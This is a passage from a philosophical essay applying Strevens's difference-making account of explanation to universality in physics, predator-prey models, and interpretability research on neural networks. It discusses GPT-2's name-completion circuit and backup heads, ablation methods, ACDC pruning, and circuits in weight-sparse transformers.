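Renormalization resembles Strevens's abstraction in that it discards whatever makes no difference to the exponent. But a magnet and a fluid are not closely similar in their fundamental physics, so the explanation does not seem cohesive. In correspondence reported in the Encyclopedia's notes, Strevens proposes another black box, in which we presuppose that the system has correlations over long distances and looks similar at different scales. We leave the varied physical basis of these features in the framework and derive the universal behaviour from that assumption.

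This works, but it leaves much of what we wanted to understand inside the box, including why such different materials all become scale-invariant. *Universality Reduced* (2022) argues that we can explain scale invariance in lower-level terms, but that we should not replace the renormalization explanation with one built from the bottom up. If this is right, Strevens can open the box, but the higher-level explanation still adds something that the contents of the box do not provide by themselves.

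Philosophers disagree about whether renormalization works by finding properties that the different systems have in common. Robert Batterman denies that it does, while Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues that it does. Reutlinger's view fits Strevens's account better, because a shared property could be the difference-maker in every case, even if physicists would not find it by comparing the particles.

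There is also a dispute about whether the explanation is causal. If Strevens's procedure starts with causes and ends with dimension and symmetry, it may have turned a causal explanation into a non-causal one. The Encyclopedia suggests that he may regard anything the procedure extracts from causal information as causal.

Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, offer a way to make this problem less pressing. They consider a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. The explanation of her failure is good because it shows what the failure depends on, and so tells us that she would have succeeded with 21 or 24. It is also true that what strawberries consist of makes no difference, but that is not why the explanation is good. If we knew only that she must fail with 23 strawberries, whatever the physics, it is doubtful that we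 would have an explanation.

By the same reasoning, we understand the exponent because we learn how it changes with dimension and symmetry. We learn how widely the explanation applies by finding that the other details are irrelevant. This fits Strevens's emphasis on difference-makers, whether or not we call the dependence causal.

### Why unlike mechanisms share a pattern

Even critics of cohesion can agree with Strevens that something is missing when very different mechanisms follow the same law and nobody can say why. According to the Encyclopedia, he has identified an important problem, since without an explanation we would have to treat the shared law as a coincidence. The BJPS Review of Books makes a similar demand in its review of Robert W Batterman's *A Middle Way*, that anyone who sets details aside should explain why they are irrelevant.

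Strevens attempts this for ecology in his chapter for Robertson and Wilson, though his main aim there is to explain why high-level models work at all. Their success is puzzling because small details can have large effects. In John Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, changing one cell can alter everything that follows. Similarly, the position of one fox can decide whether a rabbit lives, yet ecologists can often ignore positions and count only foxes and rabbits.

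Strevens answers that the details mostly cancel out. Imagine that each predator repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that has one ball for every patch of the habitat, pink if there is prey in the patch and white if there isn't. Doubling the prey doubles the share of pink balls, and doubling the predators doubles the number of draws. Over many draws, the catch will therefore be close to some constant times xy, which is the term in the equations. This requires three things:

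- The populations change through many individual events, such as births and deaths.
- The probability of each event depends only on high-level facts, such as the number of prey.
- The events are nearly independent statistically, so that one death says little about the next.

Strevens argues that the last condition can hold even though animals constantly affect one another, because events can interact and still be statistically independent. If two tossed coins collide in mid-air, each affects how the other lands, but under a wide range of conditions we can't predict how one lands from how the other does. He also allows for differences between animals. If the proportions of young, old and sick predators stay steady, we can use an average death rate, and otherwise we can count each group separately.

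The urn also works for spiders, if we think of flies arriving at webs instead of lions searching the grass. The reasoning doesn't depend on silk or stalking, so the same account can explain why both pairs of species roughly follow the equations. The pairs share a statistical structure, which two systems can do even if they aren't close together in the space of physical processes.

Strevens already has a notion that could accommodate this. He thinks we explain sodium's reaction with water better by citing a pattern that holds for all alkali metals, namely that their outer electrons are loosely bound. Potochnik notes that Strevens judges the cohesion of such patterns differently, by whether there is a single reason for them. A defender of his account could extend this standard to the Lotka-Volterra equations, critical points, and neural networks that share a behaviour. An explanation that covers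 very different mechanisms would then be incomplete until someone found why they behave alike, but the reason would not have to be physical similarity.

The change would not make "a rock or a sonic boom" an acceptable explanation of one broken window. Even if both can break glass for the same reason, that reason doesn't show which of them broke this window.

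## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 and its backup heads

A single neural network can contain more than one means of reaching the same answer, much as lions and spiders fit the same equations by different means. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit it uses to continue an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious mistake is "John". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the most studied language-model circuit.

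Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured the network's performance by its margin, the score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The network scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because it also counts any other word as a mistake.

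### One sentence through the circuit

The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads. Eighteen of them work on the example as follows:

1. At "went", two previous token heads record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads put weight on the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly, by finding the word that followed "John" last time, which is "went".
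3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and pass it on as a signal of what to avoid.
4. Also at "to", three name mover heads use the signal to put their weight on "Mary" instead of "John". They copy the name they find, which raises the score of "Mary".
5. Two negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues guess that they limit the cost of confident mistakes.

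The remaining eight are backup name mover heads, which normally do little and take over if the name movers fail.

Good evidence supports most of these descriptions. For example, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the weights of the name movers. The same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

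They also separated two parts of the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the position to avoid and the name to avoid, by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The margin was then roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to the other name, and t is 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the other name. With both reversed, the margin was −3.16, so "John" led by almost as much as "Mary" had before. With the right position but an unrelated name, it was still 2.45. For most sentences, then, the position is probably enough to explain why "Mary" wins, and Strevens's procedure would drop the name from the signal.

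If the network finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The network then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

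### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that mention three different names, so that no name is the right answer. Let F(C) be the average margin when only the circuit C works normally, and let M be the whole network. C∖K means the circuit with a set of heads K ablated as well. They proposed three criteria:

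- **Faithfulness.** The difference between F(M) and F(C) should be small.
- **Completeness.** For every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference between F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) should be small. The circuit should therefore still match the network after both suffer the same damage.
- **Minimality.** For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that ablating v makes a large difference once K is gone. In symbols, F(C∖K) and F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) should be far apart.

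The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its margin was within 0.46 of the network's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

The circuit's completeness is doubtful. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one. When Wang and colleagues ablated a random subset, or a whole class of heads, in both the circuit and the full network, the two margins stayed similar. But when they searched for the worst subset by adding one head at a time, they found sets that made the margins differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what the heads had in common.

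Every head passed the minimality test by scoring at least 1% of the original margin, which is a low bar. One backup head changed the margin only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the other name-moving heads and the negative heads had been ablated.

They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads and a few weaker members of other classes. Its margin was within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full circuit's margin was. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to include the backups. The simpler circuit does worse on completeness when K is a random set or a whole class, but the search for the worst K found similarly large failures of completeness in both circuits.

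### How the backups take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups by ablating all three name movers at once. They expected the network to fail, but the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had raised it slightly before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that did not belong to another class and now had a direct effect of more than 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends mainly to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

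Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in models of several families and sizes. The compensation usually restored only part of what an ablated head had contributed, but it varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

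More recently, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the backups in GPT-2 matter after damage. Ablating the name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues identify backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the name movers are ablated. Their method scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backups above other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.665. They also prove that measurements of single components in an intact network can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

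However, the backups may not be dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) turned a main signal down in steps instead of removing it all at once. They found that the backups' contributions changed along a straight line, a + gλ, where λ is the strength of the main signal (1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is neutral) and a and g are constants. A component that switches on only when the signal gets weak should contribute a constant amount until that point, and then more.

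Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and g is −0.9. The component contributes 0.1 in the intact network and 1 when the signal is gone. It looks idle in the intact network only because two opposing effects nearly cancel. Most of their evidence comes from larger models judging whether statements are true, but seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit follow the same law, and g is negative for all seven. If these include the backups, the backups respond to the main signal all the time, and ablation only makes the response visible.

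### Whether the backups explain an ordinary answer

Neither Strevens nor Wang and colleagues compare backup heads with backup causes, but Strevens's rules apply to the heads fairly directly. If the explanandum is that the intact network scored "Mary" above "John" on one occasion, a causal model might have two premises. The first is that the name movers put most of their weight on "Mary" and copied it, which raised the margin by at least a certain amount. The second is that everything else in the network lowered the margin by less than that amount. These premises entail that "Mary" came out ahead, and neither refers to the backups individually.

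A causal model in which the backup heads do the name movers' work would have to include the statement that the name movers were inactive, which was false on this occasion. The backup heads are in the same position as the sultan's mother when the prince's ball breaks the jar.

It doesn't matter much here whether Ahmad and colleagues are right that the backups are always responding, because a head can be active without being needed for the outcome. The negative name movers are certainly active, since ablating one of them after the other raises the circuit's margin from 3.13 to 4.07. But they lower the margin for "Mary", so an explanation of why "Mary" won needs only the condition that their effect wasn't too strong. If we wanted to explain the margin's exact value, they would be difference-makers, and so would any backup that changed it slightly.

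A counterfactual test wrongly implies that the name movers didn't matter, because GPT-2 would still have favored "Mary" without them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that methods based on such tests will systematically miss causes when several could each produce the same effect. The philosopher John Mackie, whose theory of causation Strevens rebuilt, accepted this result for people. He thought that if a gang would have sent someone else to commit a crime, the actual criminals' actions did not cause it. Strevens considers this a mistake, for the same reason that he counts the prince's throw as a cause.

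Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the recovered backup heads at the values they had in the intact network, so the backup heads could not take over. The margin then fell sharply. This is the kind of test that Woodward's theory recommends, and it shows that the name movers produced the margin on the original run, which the ordinary test misses.

But a more careful model can reintroduce the backups. It includes the claim that the backups will supply the margin if the name movers don't, leaves open which of them did, and is true throughout. Strevens seems to need cohesion to exclude this model, as he does with the unused route in Hall's neuron diagram. Cohesion is harder to apply here because four of the backups attend to the right name and copy it, just as the name movers do, so it is doubtful that the two groups carry out different kinds of process.

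If the name movers and their backups are the same kind, weakening gives a model in which some heads or other copied "Mary" strongly enough. Similarly, in the case of the two scimitars, the explanation leaves out who threw the one that killed the intruder. The backups aren't added to the explanation, but the name movers no longer appear in it individually either. That may be right for explaining why GPT-2 produced "Mary", but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know which heads to modify.

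### Explaining a damaged network

A circuit without the backup heads fails the completeness criterion, because ablating the name movers breaks the circuit but not the full network. Wang and colleagues justify the criterion by imagining a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the right answer. They say an explanation should include both because the network uses both. That seems reasonable when both circuits are working, but the backups don't do the name movers' job on an ordinary run, so the example doesn't show that the backups belong in an explanation of that run.

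The minimality criterion looks closer to Strevens's test. A head passes if it matters after the removal of at least one set of other heads, just as a cause passes Strevens's test if it is essential to at least one model. But Strevens requires the model to be true of what actually happened. A backup head passes the minimality test only in a network whose name movers we have silenced, which is a different event from the one being explained.

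Suppose we do want to explain why the network still answers "Mary" after someone has ablated the name movers. A model in which the name movers contribute nothing and the backups produce the answer is now veridical, and the backups are difference-makers. In Strevens's terms, the ablation goes into the framework. Similarly, when we ask why a man survived drinking poison, the poison goes into the framework and the antidote, like the backups, is a difference-maker.

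The ablation doesn't help explain the answer, even though it triggered the backup heads' response. In a similar case that Mueller credits to Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling toward him and ducks. The hiker survives because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he doesn't survive because of the boulder.

We might also ask why the network answers "Mary" whether or not its name movers work. A good explanation would have to include both the name movers and the backups, and describe how the backups' contribution depends on the name movers. Completeness extends this question to every possible set of ablated heads in the circuit. It is therefore a sensible requirement for a circuit meant to explain how a network responds to damage, but too strong for one meant to explain its ordinary answers.

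Researchers may not be able to separate these questions so neatly, since they want an explanation that covers many sentences. The name movers may be weak on some of them, and the backups may then contribute to the prediction without any ablation. If so, the backups help to explain the ordinary behaviour too. To find out, researchers would have to look for intact runs in which the model predicts "Mary" only because of the backups. Ablating the name movers can't show whether such runs exist.

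This kind of redundancy also occurs outside GPT-2. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted small circuits for 16 prompts from a different model. With 20 neurons each, the circuits reproduced the right word's probability almost exactly on average. For some prompts, though, ablating the circuit left much of that probability intact, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word. Such a circuit may be enough to explain the intact network's answer but be of little help in predicting what the network would do without it.

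### What the choice of ablation presupposes

The figure of 87% for the name-completion circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
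| Ablate heads at every word, not only where the circuit doesn't use them | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement values | Higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, so the test that most closely matches their specification ablates the other connections and distinguishes between words. The typical score on that test was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole network did. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which still uses the three criteria, likewise reports a set of 189 heads that performs better alone than the intact model. A circuit that outperforms its network is inaccurate if the explanandum is how strongly the network prefers an answer, but not if it is only which answer the network prefers.

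The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If we average the margins first, the circuit recovers 3.5/4.1, or about 85%. If we calculate each sentence's percentage first, we get 75% and 500%, which average 287.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, which gives lower scores on their data as well. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. This fits Strevens's account, because he measures a model's accuracy by the worst outcome it allows.

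Different ablations test explanations of different things, so there is often no single correct choice. Mean ablation leaves some information in place, as in the earlier example of capital cities. Here it preserves the information that a name comes next, so the resulting circuit explains only why the network chose "Mary" over "John". Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for anyone who also wants to know why the network produced a name at all.

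They show the same thing in a tiny network built by hand to compute what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. If we replace its activation with one from another input, nothing changes, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we set it to zero, the network loses the positions and fails.

In Strevens's terms, whatever the replacement values preserve is part of the explanation's framework, which we presuppose rather than explain. Wang and colleagues presuppose the MLP layers as well as the fact that a name comes next. They left all the MLP layers running in every test of the circuit, although the network can't do the task if we ablate every MLP layer after the first. Strevens would allow such an explanation, provided that we state the framework. Otherwise, two researchers may disagree about whether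 a component belongs in a circuit when they are really explaining different things.

### Stricter tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits against three criteria for an ideal circuit. The circuit and the whole network should each do better than the other about half the time. After the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the intact network's performance. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections on random paths added to the circuit.

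Two circuits in hand-built networks passed all three tests, but the name-completion circuit failed them all. It was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The amount of damage also depends on the ablation method. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire network when activations were replaced with those from altered sentences, but not when they were set to zero.

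The circuit failed Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although every head had passed Wang and colleagues' version. Shi and colleagues test a connection while the rest of the circuit is working, so a connection that matters only after other heads fail tends to look unnecessary. They found that they could remove about 20% of the connections with little loss of faithfulness. The smaller circuit is closer to what Strevens's procedure requires for explaining ordinary answers. But faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more connections, which they link to components such as the negative heads. Whether we can remove a connection may therefore depend on what we have already removed. The same was true of Rasputin's ropes and wounds, since either was enough to keep him from swimming.

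## The quotation-mark circuit and pruning by algorithm

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by hand, choosing at each stage which heads to test next. Other researchers have automated the search with algorithms that look even more like Strevens's procedure, because they start with the whole network and remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. None of these researchers draws the comparison with Strevens.

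### Deleting connections one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an early algorithm of this kind, called ACDC. It treats a network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge carries the output of one component to another. The researcher supplies inputs that produce the behaviour, altered inputs that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

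1. Start with the whole graph, at the output node.
2. Choose an edge that leads into this node, and replace the value it carries with its value on an altered input.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the intact network. If the replacement has increased this distance by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every edge into the node, move to the next node back, and continue until no edges remain to test.

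The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The loop closely matches Strevens's elimination, with a few differences:

| Step | ACDC | Strevens |
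|---|---|---|
| Start with | Every connection in the network | A detailed, veridical causal model |
| Try removing | One connection | One statement |
| Put in its place | The connection's value on another input | Nothing |
| Accept the removal if | The output probabilities move by less than τ | The remaining statements still causally entail the explanandum |
| Afterwards | Stop | Weaken the remaining statements |

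The lack of a weakening step matters when either of two causes is enough for the outcome. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). For inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. They set both inputs to 1 and ran ACDC, this time replacing removed values with 0. Removing the first input left the output at 1, so ACDC discarded it. Removing the second as well would have changed the output to 0, so ACDC kept it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first input instead.

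If Strevens could only delete statements, he would have the same problem with the two guards' scimitars. But he can also weaken "x = 1" and "y = 1" together to "x + y is at least 1", which treats both inputs equally. ACDC can't do this because it can only keep an edge or remove it.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network as well as the pruning method. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits large and hard to read. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense networks and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest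 networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Their nodes are much finer than whole attention heads. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel, meaning one of the numbers in a vector that a component reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight. They pruned a network in three steps:

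1. Attach a switch to every node. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays at its average over the training data.
2. Train the switches, without changing the network's weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes switched on.
3. Find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the circuit gives to the right token. A circuit that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have a loss of about 0.15.

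At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse network were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense network that was equally good at predicting Python. When Gao and colleagues ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network running, performance dropped severely. The remaining components therefore couldn't take over as GPT-2's backup heads do when its name movers are ablated.

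Training the switches may pick out a set of nodes that can do the task even though the network doesn't do it that way. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a network's weights, so that it could no longer produce the behaviour, and running several pruning methods on it. An older method that also trains switches could, in some settings, still find parts of the shuffled network that imitated the original. Gao and colleagues also rescale a pruned circuit's final scores to improve its probabilities, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a circuit's description is veridical. Gao and colleagues also interpreted the circuits for three of the tasks by hand, spending about a day on each and changing activations to check what each node did.

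### How the network closes a string

A string in Python has to end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a plain-language account of it, which together with the paper yields the following steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, the network records a single quote in one channel and a double quote in another.
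2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. The first, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The second, a quote type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the last token before the string closes, an attention head uses the detector to put most of its weight on the opening quote.
4. The head copies the classifier's value from there to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote.

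The third step works because the weight at each position is proportional to e^(qk), where k depends on the detector's value at that position and q is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the last token. Suppose, for illustration, that qk is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at the 20 other positions. The opening quote then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or about 99% of the weight. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99. With 200 other positions, the opening quote gets only 94% of the weight, but the output has the same sign, so the circuit predicts the same closing quote.

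The exact weights therefore don't matter to which quote closes the string. Strevens would replace them with the weaker statement that the head put enough weight on the opening quote and copied its type. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in similar terms, and they tested one such simplification by fixing q at a constant value across all the training data. This did less than a fifth as much harm as setting q to zero, so which token comes last makes little difference to where the head attends. Pruning had shown only that q should stay in the circuit.

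The quotation-mark circuit is unusually clear. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues chose to interpret circuits that seemed simple, and they report that in harder tasks a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Their pruning algorithm sometimes left in unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand.

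Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. They haven't managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Ablation and deletion compared

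The sparse circuits are small partly because Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, a test that is easier to pass than Strevens's. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 when a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The input a is always 1, while b is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, so its mean is 0. On one run a and b are both 1, and we want to explain why the output is 1.

Mean ablation replaces b with 0. Since 1 + 0 = 1, the output is still 1. A pruning algorithm would therefore remove b and return a circuit containing only a.

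Strevens's procedure would start with these statements:

1. a = 1.
2. b = 1.
3. The unit outputs 1 if a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

If we delete statement 2, b could be −1, and the output would then be 0. The remaining statements don't entail the outcome, so we can't delete it. We can weaken it to "b is at least 0", but no further. (If a could vary too, we would weaken both statements together to "a + b is at least 1", as we did with the rock's mass and speed, and b would still be part of the explanation.)

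Mean ablation tests one setting of the part it discards, whereas deleting a premise requires the outcome to follow whatever that part does.

Any circuit needs a condition that the rest of the network stays within some range, just as the explanation of the broken jar needs a limit on the strength of gravity. Gravity is never strong enough to stop a cannonball, so we rarely need to mention that limit. In the toy unit, however, b falls below 0 on a third of ordinary runs. If 1 is the right answer, the pruned circuit is right every time and the intact unit only two-thirds of the time, so the circuit leaves out the cause of every mistake.

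Resample ablation is better at finding such cases. Each random draw of b has a one in three chance of being −1, so ten draws would all miss it only about 2% of the time. ACDC uses values from other inputs, so it could also detect b if it compared enough pairs of inputs and had a low enough threshold. But in each comparison it takes the values for all the removed connections from the same altered input, so it doesn't test what happens when different removed connections take their values from different inputs.

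Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is "strictly weaker" than the standard used in causal scrubbing, a method of testing claims about networks. That standard requires that we can replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes in the training data, and early results suggested that it was much harder to meet. Deletion is stricter still, because it isn't limited to values that occur in the data.

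They nonetheless think that mean ablation loses little faithfulness. An average may be a value the node never takes, but they expect unusual values to harm performance much more often than improve it, so a circuit is unlikely to look better than it is. The toy unit is an exception, since 0 is an ordinary value of b, and setting b to 0 removes the runs on which b interferes.

The same thing could happen with many small influences. Suppose that a circuit favours the right token by a margin of 1, and that 100 discarded nodes each add an independent amount to that margin, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their total then has a standard deviation of 1. If it follows a bell curve, it will reverse the circuit's answer about 16% of the time. If every node is fixed at its mean, the total is always 0 and the answer never reverses.

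A better defence is that if the intact network closes its strings correctly, the discarded nodes can't have reversed the circuit's answer on those inputs. This shows that the nodes didn't interfere, but it doesn't show that an explanation can omit the condition that nothing outside the circuit outweighed its effect. Including that condition keeps the explanation short, because it is one weak statement and doesn't require describing thousands of nodes. But researchers would have to check how often the condition fails, which they can't do with mean ablation.

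### What the threshold trades away

Strevens's test for deletion has no threshold, since it checks only whether the remaining statements entail the outcome. ACDC's threshold seems closer to his willingness to give up some accuracy for generality. Conmy and colleagues tried different thresholds on a small transformer that predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring, a written description of what a piece of code does. The margin in the table is the average score of the right name minus that of a wrong one.

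| Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence from the network | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole network) | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The 258-edge circuit favours the right name slightly more than the network does, which matters only if we want to explain the size of the margin. The 34-edge circuit favours a wrong name on average, so it doesn't explain why the network tends to favour the right one.

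This can happen because ACDC applies its threshold to each removal separately, so many small losses add up. After n removals, the divergence can reach nτ. For the 34-edge circuit, this limit is about 1,343 × 0.095, or 128. The actual divergence was far smaller, but the threshold did little to guarantee this. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a target for the finished circuit.

Their target is still an average. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 could give the right quotation mark a probability of 86% on every string. Another circuit with the same loss could give it 99.9% on 95 strings out of 100 and only 5% on the other five, getting those five wrong. The second circuit is much less accurate by Strevens's worst-case standard, but the pruning algorithm treats the two as equal.

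It is also unclear whether a looser threshold makes a circuit more general. When we allowed more error in the explanation of Boyle's law, the model became true of a wider range of gases. Allowing more error in a circuit leaves it with fewer parts, but the smaller circuit may not be more general. Gao and colleagues report that they can make their circuits as accurate as they like by including more edges, so a researcher has to choose a trade-off between size and error.

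### Small circuits and general explanations

In the toy unit, the smaller circuit is less general. The pruned circuit contains only a, but the test that supports it holds b at 0, so the circuit amounts to the description "a = 1 and b = 0", which is false of the run we wanted to explain. Strevens's version, "a = 1 and b is at least 0", has an extra part but covers more cases, because it is true whether b is 0 or 1.

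A circuit's size also doesn't measure how specific its description is. A list of nine edges with their exact weights may be true of only one network, while the description "a head finds the opening quote and copies its type" could be true of many, including some that use hundreds of edges to do this.

Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two fixed values, depending on whether it was above or below a cutoff, and checked whether the circuit could still do its task. If it can, the exact activations made no difference, and we can weaken our description of them to "high" or "low". This often worked, although the results were noisy. For a given total number of weights, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made this kind of weakening harder.

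A circuit may also apply to only a limited range of inputs. Gao and colleagues use the same switches for every input in a task, so each circuit covers the whole task rather than a single example. Their bracket-counting circuit shows what can happen on inputs outside the task. The network has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list.

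Suppose, with invented numbers, that each open bracket counts as 1 and the cutoff is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the network can tell them apart. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, and the network treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and found it in the full network. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability.

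The circuit could predict these mistakes because its description includes the averaging, which works the same way on long and short lists. A list of the same nodes and edges, without an account of what they compute, would be just as small but much harder to apply to new inputs.

Some components may also do different things outside the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. It also finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers are individually interpretable, far more than in dense ones. In the quotation-mark circuit, Gao and colleagues found a channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even across the full training data. They chose it as a particularly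 clear example, and not every node is as consistent.

An explanation of the sparse network might also apply to dense ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with maps that translate each network's activations into the other's. They gave both networks a double-quoted string, shifted the sparse network's quote type channel toward its value for a single quote, and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

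This suggests that the dense network also represents the type of quote and uses it to close the string. The evidence is limited, because the sparse network was trained to match the dense one, and similarities between networks trained separately would be stronger evidence. But if both networks find the opening quote and copy its type, one explanation could cover both, even though the circuits in dense networks are typically much larger.

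## The exclusive-or network and its many sufficient circuits

Gao and colleagues describe one circuit for closing a string, but a network can contain several circuits that each reproduce its behaviour. This happens even with very simple functions, such as exclusive-or, which takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

### Six circuits in four units

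Here is an invented four-unit network that computes exclusive-or and is small enough to check by hand. The notation max(0, …) means that a negative result becomes 0. The network adds the values of units 1, 2 and 3, subtracts twice the value of unit 4, and outputs 1 if the total is more than 0.5.

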